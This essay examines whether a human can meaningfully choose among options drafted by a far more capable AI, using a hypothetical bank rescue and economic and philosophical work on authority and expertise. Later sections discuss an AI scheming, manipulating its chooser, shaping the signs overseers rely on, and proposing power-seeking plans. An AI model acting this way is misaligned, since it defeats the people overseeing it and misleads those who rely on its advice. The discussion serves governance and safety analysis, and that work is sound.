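# Whether a Person Can Meaningfully Choose Among Options Written by a Far More Capable AI

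## The question and the terms it needs

A person who asks an AI system for possible courses of action and then picks one keeps the right to decide but hands over the work of finding and describing the options. With today's chatbots, this resembles the old division of labour between a politician and a policy staff. It becomes more puzzling if the system is far more capable than the person at the task on which it advises, because the person may then have no good way to tell a strong option from a weak one. Whether the pick is still a real exercise of judgment and control is a question for AI governance, but many of the ideas that help in thinking about it come from other fields. Economists have studied bosses who approve proposals they know little about, and moral philosophers have asked why it matters that an outcome came about through somebody's choice.

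### Leaders who consult AI and say that they decide

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI tools for a "second opinion". *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that he asked questions such as "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" His spokesman said that nothing security-sensitive went into the tools and that the answers served as a rough guide. According to Euronews, Kristersson also said that AI does not replace political decision-making. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI ethics at Umeå University, objected to the practice. She argued that an AI system has no political opinion and only rephrases views from its training, and that the more a leader relies on it for simple things, the greater the risk of trusting it too much. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she said. Mathias Sundin,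 a member of Sweden's AI Commission, thought Kristersson had used AI correctly.

In October 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae-myung wanted the heads of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service to attend Cabinet meetings. The opposition objected that this would undermine the investigators' independence, since their cases could involve the president. Lee responded by posting an answer from Google's chatbot under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the answer, the objection contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places both bodies under the president's authority. Opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and published answers that supported their side (The Korea Times, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, 2026). One of them, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

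Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern. Lee said he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show how badly the criticism got basic facts wrong. The timing supports his account, because he had been calling for the agency heads to attend since January. Lee had already decided and was looking for support, so this was hardly a choice among options that an AI had written.

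In Britain, the government makes the claim as an institution. A freedom-of-information request showed that neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used chatbots for ministerial business since taking up their posts. A government spokesperson told Tech.eu in June 2026 that AI tools support the work these ministers direct, and that ministers focus on steering that work and "making the final decisions". One such tool, Consult, sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had used ChatGPT in his ministerial work, though his department told Eastern Eye that it was no substitute for officials' advice. The newer arrangement may matter more here, because a minister who never opens a chatbot can still choose among options that AI has shaped a level or two below them.

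Some leaders give outsiders no way to assess how they use AI. Donald Trump has confirmed that he uses AI but declined to explain how, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*.

These cases show that the practice exists and that leaders feel a need to defend it, but none involves an adviser whose advice people can't evaluate. Anybody can read the Korean statute, and a Swedish civil servant can look up what other countries have done. This makes it easy to accept the usual defence, that the human makes the decision. However, *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*, a column in The Business Times, points out that AI can also sway the human's judgment, though experiments are needed to show how far. An adviser beyond human evaluation is a harder case and needs a separate example.

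### A minister, a bank and three plans

Suppose a finance minister learns on a Sunday morning that a large bank cannot open on Monday. Her ministry's AI system writes three plans. The first sells the bank to a bigger rival and has the state guarantee the buyer against losses on the bad loans. The second has the state take over the bank, and the shareholders lose everything. The third closes the bank, aims to repay small savers in full, and puts the losses on bondholders and large depositors. Each plan comes with a two-page summary and several hundred pages of contracts, cash-flow forecasts and predictions of what other banks will do. The minister can read the summaries, but neither she nor her officials can work out in a day whether the forecasts are sound, and on some points a year might not be enough. If she signs nothing, the bank goes into ordinary insolvency on Monday morning and its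 customers cannot reach their money.

The minister is the *chooser*, the person who picks one of the options and has the right to decide. The AI system that writes the options is the *proposer*, and the three plans are the *menu*. The *default* is what happens if the chooser rejects every option, which here is insolvency on Monday. The default determines how much the chooser would lose by rejecting the whole menu, and in this case the loss would be large.

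The *capability gap* is how much better the proposer is than the chooser at a given task. The same system may be far better than the minister at designing bank rescues but no better at knowing what her coalition partners will tolerate. A wide gap is troubling because of its effect on *evaluation*, which means judging how good an option is rather than producing one. A chooser who cannot evaluate the options may still accept the proposer's answer out of trust, which is called *deference*. People sensibly defer to doctors and engineers every day.

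### Formal and real authority

The minister certainly has the right to decide, but how much she controls is a separate question. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists a precise way to separate the two. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over what gets decided. Shareholders formally control a board that the top executives may dominate, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole also observe that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. On their account, who has real authority depends on who has the information.

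Their model has a boss and a subordinate who face several possible projects. All of the projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would be very bad, so a boss who knows nothing would never pick one on her own. Doing nothing is worth zero. The boss's best project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite project is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures how far their interests agree. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises with her effort, and the subordinate learns the same with probability e. If the boss has formal authority, she can expect

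EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The first term covers the case in which she is informed and takes the project she likes best. The second covers the case in which she has learned nothing, the subordinate has learned everything, and she approves his proposal because αB is better than zero and better than choosing blindly from a set that includes a disastrous project. She could overrule him but has no reason to. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and they conclude that the subordinate then has real but not formal authority.

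A sensible boss approves a proposal when she cannot evaluate it and believes that the adviser's interests are close enough to her own, so the argument does not require her to be lazy or weak. The bank example strengthens the case for approval. If refusing brings a loss of D instead of the model's payoff of zero, approving beats refusing by αB + D. A menu of three plans does not by itself restore the minister's control. If she cannot tell the plans apart on the points that matter to her, she will sign the recommended one or pick blindly.

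The model also suggests one reason the boss might stay uninformed. The better informed and more trustworthy her adviser is, the less she gains by understanding the matter herself. She keeps studying until the expected gain from a little more study, (1 − αe)B, no longer justifies the effort. For illustration, that gain is 0.75B when α and e are both 0.5, but about 0.15B when α is 0.9 and e is 0.95.

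Time pressure has the same effect. In a variant of the model, the boss can investigate only after a proposal is submitted, and every hour of delay forfeits some of the project's profit. If we ignore interest, which hardly matters over a single day, she should sign at once when α/(1 − α) is at least hT, where T is the time left and h is the initial chance per hour that study will reveal what the project is worth. If the minister has 24 hours and a 10 per cent chance per hour of learning what the plan is worth, she should sign without study if α is about 0.71 or more. If a wider capability gap reduces her chance to 1 per cent per hour, the threshold drops to about 0.19. She should then sign at once even if she expects the proposer's favourite plan to be worth only a fifth of what the best plan would be worth to her.

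Aghion and Tirole's own model shows an important limit on how far this carries over to an AI proposer. The boss's formal authority becomes useless only because no project the subordinate would propose can leave her worse off than doing nothing. If one of the serious candidates would leave her worse off, she can withhold approval until the subordinate shows her that his proposal is a different one, so the power to refuse is enough to get information from him. But this works only with what economists call hard information, which the listener can verify without effort or expense once she has it. A proof that the minister cannot follow does not help her here, and much of the dispute is over how much an AI system could show her in a form she can check.

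The model has two other limits. Its boss knows α, but the minister has to estimate it from the system's record or other people's tests, and if her estimate is too high, the case for signing fails. (α can be below 1 even if the system has no ambitions of its own, because of a badly written brief or a flaw in training.) The model also covers only who has done the investigating, not differences in competence. Its boss can learn everything the subordinate knows if she works hard enough and has some luck. The minister may be unable to do that with a far more capable AI, however hard she works, which would make rubber-stamping more likely than the model implies.

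### Three senses of "meaningful"

Aghion and Tirole measure control by whose preferred project goes ahead. People sometimes call a choice meaningful in this sense, because it changes the outcome in the direction the chooser wants. They may also mean that it expresses the chooser's own values, such as a belief that small savers should come before taxpayers, or that it makes her fairly answerable, so that others can demand reasons from her and blame her if the reasons are poor.

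Philosophers have written a good deal about the last of these. Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, starts from the fact that whether an outcome came from a person's choice can make a crucial difference to how we judge that person morally. Much then depends on what sort of opportunity the person had to choose. Most people think it is more urgent to prevent harms that the victims could not have avoided by choosing well than harms that they could have. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on substantive responsibility*, examines Scanlon's proposal that the value of having opportunities to choose explains such judgments.

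A choice can be meaningful in one of the three senses but not in another, as the minister's Sunday shows. Suppose she signs the plan marked "recommended" because the system has been right before. The bank reopens, the losses are small, and either of the other plans would have gone worse by her own standards. Her choice affected the outcome in the way she wanted, but it didn't reflect any view of hers about savers and taxpayers. A minister from the opposite party who trusted the same system would have signed the same plan.

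Suppose instead that she reads the summaries closely and picks the third plan because she decides that small savers must come first. Her choice expresses her values about as well as any choice could. But the outcome goes against those values, because a clause on collateral, deep in the annexes, ties up the fund meant to repay the savers. They wait two years for money that the first plan would have given them on Monday.

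Answerability can remain when both of the others are gone. If the minister signs the top plan unread between two meetings, with hours to spare, her signature neither steers the result nor reflects what she cares about, but parliament can still fairly hold it against her. Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* gives a similar everyday example, in which a person facing a deadline clicks "Agree" on software terms without time to read them. The bank case differs because software terms are at least readable. If no human could have found the collateral clause, it seems harsh to blame the minister for it, but less harsh to blame her, or her government, for relying on plans that nobody could check. The law has its own tests for such cases, which can be applied without settling the moral question.

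The British formula that ministers make the final decisions establishes their formal authority and gives the public somebody to question. It leaves open whether those decisions go the way the ministers want and reflect their values.

### Three positions

People who think about whether a person can meaningfully choose among options written by a far more capable AI fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that a person who picks by her own aims among options somebody else wrote is still exercising judgment, as leaders with expert staffs always have. The second holds that a chooser who cannot evaluate the options has control in name only, whatever the constitution provides. The third holds that a less capable chooser can make a real choice if she has enough help judging the options, for instance from a second AI system whose task is to find faults in the first one's plans.

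In the model's terms, the first camp holds that the minister is informed about what matters most, since she knows better than any machine what she and her voters want from a bank rescue. The second camp sets E close to zero and reaches the same conclusion as Aghion and Tirole. The third thinks the right methods can raise E by making the options easier to understand, which is largely an empirical claim.

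## The case that choosing among options is still judgment

People who think the minister really chooses usually argue that her adviser's job is to know what each plan would do, while hers is to know what matters. Nobody expects a finance minister to build a cash-flow model, but she does have to decide whether small savers should come before taxpayers, and she can't get that answer from a model. On this view, an AI system that is far better than she is at designing bank rescues takes over only the adviser's work.

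### Ends, means and informed consent

The closest everyday parallel is a patient's informed consent. A surgeon knows far more than the patient about the operation, but in many countries the law leaves the decision to the patient and requires the surgeon to explain the main risks and the alternatives. The patient needn't understand how the anaesthetic works to make that decision. If one treatment offers more years of life and another fewer years with less pain, the right choice depends on how the patient wants to live, and the surgeon has no special knowledge of that.

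In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think significant. The patient, a diabetic woman, had faced a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention it, partly because she believed that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. Under the court's rule, the patient's values help determine which facts the doctor must disclose. An AI proposing options could follow the same rule when it writes a two-page summary.

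The bank rescue fits this pattern if the summaries are accurate. Suppose the first plan, selling the bank, would cost taxpayers €6 billion and leave small savers untouched, while the third, closing it, would cost €1 billion but carry a 10 per cent chance that savers wait a year for their money. The choice depends on whether sparing savers that risk is worth €5 billion. A minister who thinks the wait would be as bad as losing €20 billion counts the risk as a €2 billion loss and chooses the third plan, while one who puts the harm at €80 billion counts it as €8 billion and chooses the first. Neither has read the annexes, but their values still decide the outcome.

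The same figures show how much the choice depends on the adviser. If the true chance of a long wait is 50 per cent, the first minister should count the risk as €10 billion and sell too. She would have picked the wrong plan by her own standards, even though she made no mistake about what matters. The argument therefore reduces her need for good information but doesn't remove it. She can leave several hundred pages unread as long as she has good reason to believe a handful of numbers.

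Ends and means are also harder to separate in practice than in the example. People often discover what they care about by going through the details. A minister who is content to let large depositors take losses may change her mind when she learns that one of them is a hospital, but she won't have that chance if the summary leaves the hospital out. Patients have the same difficulty, and doctors deal with it by asking and answering questions. A patient can also get a second opinion from a doctor of similar ability, which may not be possible with a far more capable AI.

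### Trusting experts one cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defends the kind of trust that the minister would need. He imagines a layperson who has not done the research behind a claim and perhaps never could, and who can't assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig argues that her belief in the claim is still rational if she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. Otherwise, people's beliefs would, strangely, become less rational as their society learned more, since each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

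Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and analysts measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they needed. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. If a physicist may put her name to a result she could not have checked, a minister may presumably sign a rescue plan on similar terms.

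However, Hardwig's conclusion goes further than defenders of the minister's choice would like. He holds that a rational layperson should usually not make up her own mind on matters of expertise. She may raise objections, but she must let the expert judge them, even if an objection still seems good to her. This supports the minister's reliance on the AI's forecasts but gives her no say over them. She has something left to decide only if who should bear the losses is not also a question for experts. Most defenders would say it isn't, and Hardwig limits his argument to claims that evidence can bear on.

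He does allow laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to the expert's peers, who can test the expert's arguments directly and will catch any dishonesty. A human surgeon has thousands of peers, but if an AI system far exceeds every human at bank rescues, only other AI systems could check it in this way.

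### Many advisers, and control without equal ability

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each built for particular tasks and guided by concrete human goals. He denies that a single agent with its own broad aims is necessary. Advisory systems could suggest options along with their projected costs, benefits and risks. Drexler considers human oversight of AI planning valuable and sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines. His later writing describes "open agencies", in which some AI systems draft plans, others criticise them, and people choose among them.

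Drexler also considers the worry that a very capable adviser would manipulate its clients. He accepts that training a system to produce good results favours manipulation. If developers score the system on how the bank rescue turns out, it can raise its score by steering the minister towards whichever plan it rates highest. Drexler proposes optimising instead for results conditional on an action. Developers then score the system on how accurately it forecasts what would follow if she chose each plan, and it gains nothing from her choosing one over another. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing, since clients may prefer advice they enjoy. Such forecasts are also hard to score, because she will carry out only one plan and nobody will observe what the other two would have done.

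Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can control AI systems without matching their abilities. They draw on methods engineers already use for other complex systems, such as audits, monitoring, strict limits on access, and fail-safes that stop a system when something goes wrong. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Many organisations already keep brilliant employees within bounds, which supports the argument that the more capable party need not be in charge.

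Most of these methods limit what a system can do, but the minister's problem is whether to believe its output. A fail-safe can halt an automated trading program within seconds, but it can't undo the sale of a bank. She could still use part of this approach by releasing the state guarantee in stages and stopping if early losses exceed the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as forecasting political events. Their argument is therefore strongest where the capability gap is modest, and a defender who grants a very wide gap needs some other reason to trust the forecasts.

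### Judging an expert without being one

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can be justified in trusting one of two rival experts over the other without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to rate them (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

If one AI system wrote all three plans, however, its credentials, interests and track record are the same for each. That evidence can help the minister decide whether to believe the summaries, but not which plan to pick. This suits the division between ends and means, because she needs trustworthy facts from the adviser and can do the picking herself. She would face Goldman's problem only if she consulted a second system whose forecasts conflicted with the first one's.

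A novice can also read the arguments of two experts who disagree. Goldman calls statements esoteric if the novice can't tell whether they are true, and most of what matters in an expert dispute is esoteric. But she may notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. He counts this as a fallible sign of greater expertise, which she can use without understanding the subject. Speed and smoothness are weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. They are almost worthless with AI systems, because a chatbot can reply to any objection within seconds, in good prose, whether or not the reply is sound. Answering every objection also becomes a weaker sign if both systems can always produce something that looks like a rebuttal.

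Agreement looks more promising, since a minister could put the same question to twenty systems before lunch. Goldman shows with probability theory why the number alone means little. Let H be the claim that the third plan will repay savers on time, and suppose the first system endorses H 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 30 per cent of the time when it is false. If the minister began at even odds, the endorsement takes her to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A second endorsement multiplies her odds by

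P(second endorses H | first endorses H, and H is true) / P(second endorses H | first endorses H, and H is false).

If the second system is equally accurate and its errors are independent, this factor is again 3 and her confidence rises to 90 per cent. If it agrees with the first system 95 per cent of the time when H is true and 80 per cent of the time when H is false, the factor is about 1.2 and her confidence rises to only 78 per cent. If it agrees equally often whether H is true or false, the factor is 1 and its agreement adds nothing, as with a guru's blind followers. Goldman calls such an adviser a "non-discriminating reflector". AI models trained in similar ways may make many of the same errors, which would push the factor towards 1.

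Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify trainees who have mastered what the examiners regard as fundamental. This works for a newly qualified surgeon, whose examiners are surgeons, but no human examiner has comparable expertise to a system that far exceeds all humans at the task. Testers can still give the system problems whose answers they already know or will soon learn, but then the certificate is a track record. They can also ask other AI systems to grade it, which brings back the problem of shared errors.

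An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors but only 5 per cent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A minister can likewise ask who built her AI system, and whether that company lends to the failing bank or sells software to the likely buyer. She will find it much harder to learn whether training has given the system a tendency that conflicts with her aims, such as telling users what they want to hear. Goldman notes that outsiders find a bias across a whole field harder to detect than one expert's financial interest. A bias shared by all the leading AI systems would be hard to detect for the same reason, because asking another system would not expose it.

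### Where a track record is enough

Goldman thinks track record may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's answers when they are given may still be able to count how many were right, because a claim can be esoteric at one time and easy to check later. In 2000, few people could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Similarly, a customer who doesn't know what is wrong with an air conditioner can tell that it works again. Because there were many possible things to try, a mechanic who succeeds repeatedly is unlikely to be guessing.

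The strongest support for defenders is that a chooser can check an expert's record no matter how capable the expert is. She can verify that a system forecasts hospital admissions well, even if its method is far beyond her, because she sees each result within days and can check hundreds of similar forecasts. She can then take the numbers as given and concentrate on what the hospital should give up to make room for the patients.

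Large banks fail too rarely for the minister to judge the system by its record. Suppose she wants to be 95 per cent confident that its plans fail no more than one time in twenty. If the cases are independent and equally difficult, she needs 59 successes in a row. That would take a little over a year if the system made one decision a week, but almost six centuries in a country that loses one large bank a decade. Developers would replace the system many times before then, and the record of an old version is only partial evidence about a new one. Even a successful rescue doesn't show that another plan wouldn't have gone better.

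The ministry can improve on this by testing parts of a plan. It can soon check forecasts of how much customers will withdraw on Monday or what the bank's bonds will trade at on Tuesday, and thousands of past forecasts could show whether the system gets such things right. If the minister's choice depends mostly on quantities like these, she has a respectable basis for it. She can learn less from the record about how the parts of a plan interact in a crisis unlike earlier ones, and some disasters, such as the collateral clause that ties up the savers' fund, may come from those interactions. So a track record supports the case for choice best on routine and reversible decisions, and much less on the rare ones for which a leader would most like expert help.

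### Reasons, responsibility and blame

Even trustworthy facts may not be enough for control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for such control, with weapons and self-driving cars in mind. The *tracking* condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

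A well-aligned proposer could meet the tracking condition even if the minister were not the person tracing requires. Suppose the system models her priorities closely and would redraft all three plans if she came to care more about taxpayers or if property prices fell overnight. Its work responds to her reasons and to the facts. She knows that parliament will hold her responsible, which is half of what tracing requires. The other half is understanding, and she may have little idea what the plans could do to the rest of the banking system.

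Defenders have two replies. First, tracing requires at least one suitable person, who need not be the minister, so an engineer or an official who tested the system might qualify. Second, tracing concerns what the system can do and may cause, and someone could know from long testing how often and how badly its plans fail without being able to follow any particular plan. Both replies are reasonable for a moderate gap in capability but become harder to sustain as the gap widens. If the system's worst failures would surprise everyone who built or tested it, nobody in the chain meets the tracing condition. Perfect tracking wouldn't help, because it can secure the outcome the minister wants without requiring her to judge anything, as when she signed the recommended plan on trust.

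Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, even though that person had only limited control. She calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them little practice at the kind of flying they suddenly had to do. A minister who signs a plan she can't evaluate risks taking the blame in a similar way, and a rule that humans must make the final decision would build in that risk.

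A minister has more freedom than a pilot in a falling aircraft, because well before the crisis she could have paid for independent tests or insisted on simpler plans. But Elish's cases show that people can be held responsible for outcomes they barely controlled, so defenders can't rely on the minister's accountability to make their case.

### Must an adviser's mind be comparable to ours?

Rost (2026) argues more generally, in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, that theories of political authority have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls wanted governments to justify their power with reasons that citizens can follow. For Philip Pettit, people are free only if they can contest what the powerful do, which requires them to recognise arbitrary interference. Joseph Raz asked for less, holding that an authority is legitimate if obeying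 it helps people act on reasons they already have. People can judge this without following the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its record.

Rost uses central banks to explain what a wide gap in capability would change. A central bank publishes minutes, its governor testifies before legislators, and politicians can decline to reappoint the governor. If the minutes are uninformative, the testimony and appointments still restrain the bank. All three checks depend on overseers who can assess the bank's performance, which legislators with staff economists can do. Rost argues that the three would weaken together if an AI system were far more capable than its overseers. Better tools might help if people simply couldn't see the system's reasoning, but not if human minds couldn't follow it even with every step shown.

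Rost mainly examines an AI system with binding authority over some area of government, whereas the minister's system only advises. Defenders can therefore accept much of his argument and say it explains why she should keep the last word. Rost himself invokes David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that whoever knows more has the right to rule. A court made a similar distinction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It let Wisconsin judges consult a proprietary score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, with warnings about its limits, but the score could not determine the sentence. Rost observes that this distinction is sustainable when the capability gap is modest, because judges can still exercise their own judgment. He leaves open whether it holds when the gap is radical, and he expects it to come under strain as AI takes on advisory roles, well before superintelligence.

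The distinction between adviser and ruler therefore doesn't answer him by itself, since an adviser whom nobody can assess may rule in practice. A better answer, which starts from Raz, is that people can give a system a role without understanding how it thinks if they can judge the results. Rost calls this the most promising path to legitimacy. He suggests limiting AI authority to areas in which people can assess outcomes and having several systems check one another. Both ideas also apply to advice. But he warns that a far more capable system might anticipate and shape the measures people use to assess it, and that its interventions could make it very hard to know what would otherwise have happened. The answer therefore works for decisions whose results outsiders can measure independently. It doesn't cover the minister's decision that Sunday unless her system has built its record on cases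 much like this one.

### Choosing whether to defer

One can make the case for choice without claiming that the minister judges each plan. On this view, her real decision is whether to defer to an AI system at all, and on which matters. She could make that decision months before any bank fails, with time to hear from people who have tested the system, and her signature on Sunday would only carry it out. Patients do something similar when they compare surgeons carefully and then leave the technique to the one they choose.

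*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out conditions for a far larger act of deference, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. For that to go well, the systems must not be *scheming*, or secretly working against the people who rely on them. They must be aligned and competent even on work that people can hardly check, and wise enough to judge well where feedback is poor or missing. They must also remain *corrigible*, so that some group of humans or human-run institution can still correct them. People would keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

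That last provision again divides ends from means, this time on the largest possible scale. The other conditions are harder for a chooser to establish than anything on Goldman's list, because they require good performance where the track record is thin. The minister could not confirm them herself and would have to trust the people who tested the system, as Hardwig's layperson trusts one expert's opinion of another. Redwood Research suggests aiming for AI systems that match top human experts in ability and judgment, but admits that nobody really knows what level is enough. It also notes that people can defer on some tasks and not on others, so a ministry could begin with tasks where a mistake would show up early and do little damage.

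## The case that choosing without evaluating is control in name only

A ministry that hands a task to an AI system can learn from early mistakes only if they show up early, and in a bank rescue they may not. According to the second camp, a minister who can't tell a sound rescue plan from an unsound one has no basis for choosing between them. Her aims may be clear and the law may require her signature, but in this camp's view the outcome was settled before she received the options. Some members of the camp expect advanced AI systems to deceive their users. Others think an honest system would leave her in much the same position, so making AI better behaved would not resolve their objection.

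### Outputs that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and several of them concern people's inability to check what such a system produces. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking.) A system smarter than its users in some field considers options they would never think of, so they can't review everything it considered. The results of its output also depend on the real world, which nobody fully understands. And people want the output because the system has information they don't, at least that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. Yudkowsky concludes that they won't know enough to work out everything else those actions would do. If they could foresee every effect of the AI's plan, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans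 in that field.

He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

Goldman used the same example to argue nearly the opposite, that a customer who knows nothing about air conditioners can tell when one is working. Both points are right, but they concern different effects. A medieval king would feel the cold air within a minute, but he wouldn't learn what the refrigerant does to the atmosphere. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, and the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland didn't warn that these gases could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. The manufacturers hadn't known about the danger either, so nobody had hidden it from customers.

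People never foresee all the effects of a plan, even their own, yet they still choose better than chance. The minister only has to foresee enough to rank three options. Yudkowsky is considering a much larger decision, which is whether to use an AI system for what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. A mistake there would be final. He says that with unlimited retries, people would eventually find out which ideas work. His argument is therefore strongest for decisions that are both new and irreversible, and a bank rescue is only mildly so.

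He also argues that a system which understands its own situation can choose its outputs to deceive people, even about how capable it is. This would leave the minister worse off than if she were simply ignorant. The system might have included the signs she relies on to tell good plans from bad ones, such as a frank paragraph on risks, because it predicted that she would look for them.

### Whether a plan is already an action

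In a long written exchange with Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that systems which solve intellectual problems seemed less dangerous than systems which try to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered, "Every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world." If a powerful system has the wrong aims and people act on what it writes, he argued, it makes no difference that its developers call the work intellectual. On this view, even if a plan does nothing until the minister signs it, her signature is one of the steps by which it takes effect. A system that can predict her well enough can account for her decision in its plan, as it accounts for the bond market.

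Ngo replied that a system trained mainly to make predictions might understand the world much better than people do and still have little tendency to pursue goals in it. He gave the example of an AI that proves theorems far beyond human level but has no aims outside mathematics. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought that if one machine-readable proof of a hard conjecture would save the world, a fairly shallow system might plausibly supply it. But he saw no significant overlap between that task and helping people solve AI *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend.

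Much depends on whether the system searches for the plan that would protect the most deposits if the ministry carried it out, or for the document that would protect the most deposits if the minister read it. Drexler's conditional scoring is meant to keep it to the first search, in which the minister's moods and blind spots don't matter. But if developers reward plans that ministers approve, the system learns what ministers approve, which can push it toward the second search even if the developers didn't intend that.

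John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that a system which only searches for plans would still be a problem. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a conversation with him, uses the example of asking an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) for a plan to cure cancer. Most conceivable plans would fail. Wentworth expects most of the ones that work to involve gathering power and resources in ways that people would object to, because power helps with almost any goal, while respecting human values is a complicated extra condition that few plans happen to meet. Asking for 100 plans and discarding the harmful ones may not help, because a researcher may not be able to tell which ones are harmful and may have to read a vast number before finding a good one. Wentworth thinks people wrongly imagine that about half of the 100 would be reasonable.

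A commenter on the post, apparently Ngo from the context, objects that the argument has the same structure whatever the task is. It clearly fails if the task is to win a chess game against a grandmaster rather than to cure cancer, because chess programs search through moves without seizing power. It may well succeed if the task is to take over the galaxy. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to say where the danger begins. One commenter suggested that this depends on how hard a task is and how cut off it is from the real world. That would separate a bank rescue from chess, but it doesn't fix the point at which tasks become dangerous.

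### The client's ignorance

Wentworth also makes an argument that applies even if nothing is wrong with the adviser. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), he argues that some people probably know which presidential orders would raise America's GDP efficiently, but that the president can't distinguish them from the millions who wrongly claim to know. Jeff Bezos can't buy a cure for cancer for the same reason, even if somebody could turn a billion dollars into one. Wentworth also cites Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, the same year an English farmer protected his family by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have paid for any treatment in Europe, but he had no way to tell which of the remedies healers offered was the right one.

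In 2023 Wentworth applied this to the popular idea of having AI systems do the research on how to make AI safe. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven lines, all perpendicular to each other, which is impossible on a flat sheet. If things go well, the expert works out what the client needs and quietly ignores the rest. But the expert can also hand over something that only looks right, or both can leave wrongly believing they understood each other.

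Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to limit what people can outsource more than the expert's lack of skill or honesty does. Clients who know too little ask the wrong questions and tend not to notice when the answer has failed them, so they lose the usual chance to correct a mistake and try again. Clearer presentation helps only up to a point, because whoever designs it has to know what the reader is likely to get wrong. Whoever writes the minister's two-page summary, for example, would have to realise that she will assume nobody else has a claim on the savers' fund.

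This argument can seem to prove too much, since laypeople work with experts all the time. If the minister can't recognise a good plan from an AI system, she presumably can't recognise one from her officials either, yet governments have rescued plenty of banks. One answer is that officials' plans tend to fail in ways that other officials have seen before, which may not be true of plans from a far more capable system. Wentworth treats the client's ignorance as a matter of degree, and he thinks a client who understands somewhat more will usually do somewhat better. His position is therefore less bleak than Yudkowsky's, and it makes the chooser's understanding of the options something to measure.

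### The heir who hires a manager

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, invest the money and make the decisions a parent would make. Some of the many applicants are "saints", who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and others are "schemers", who want the company for their own purposes.

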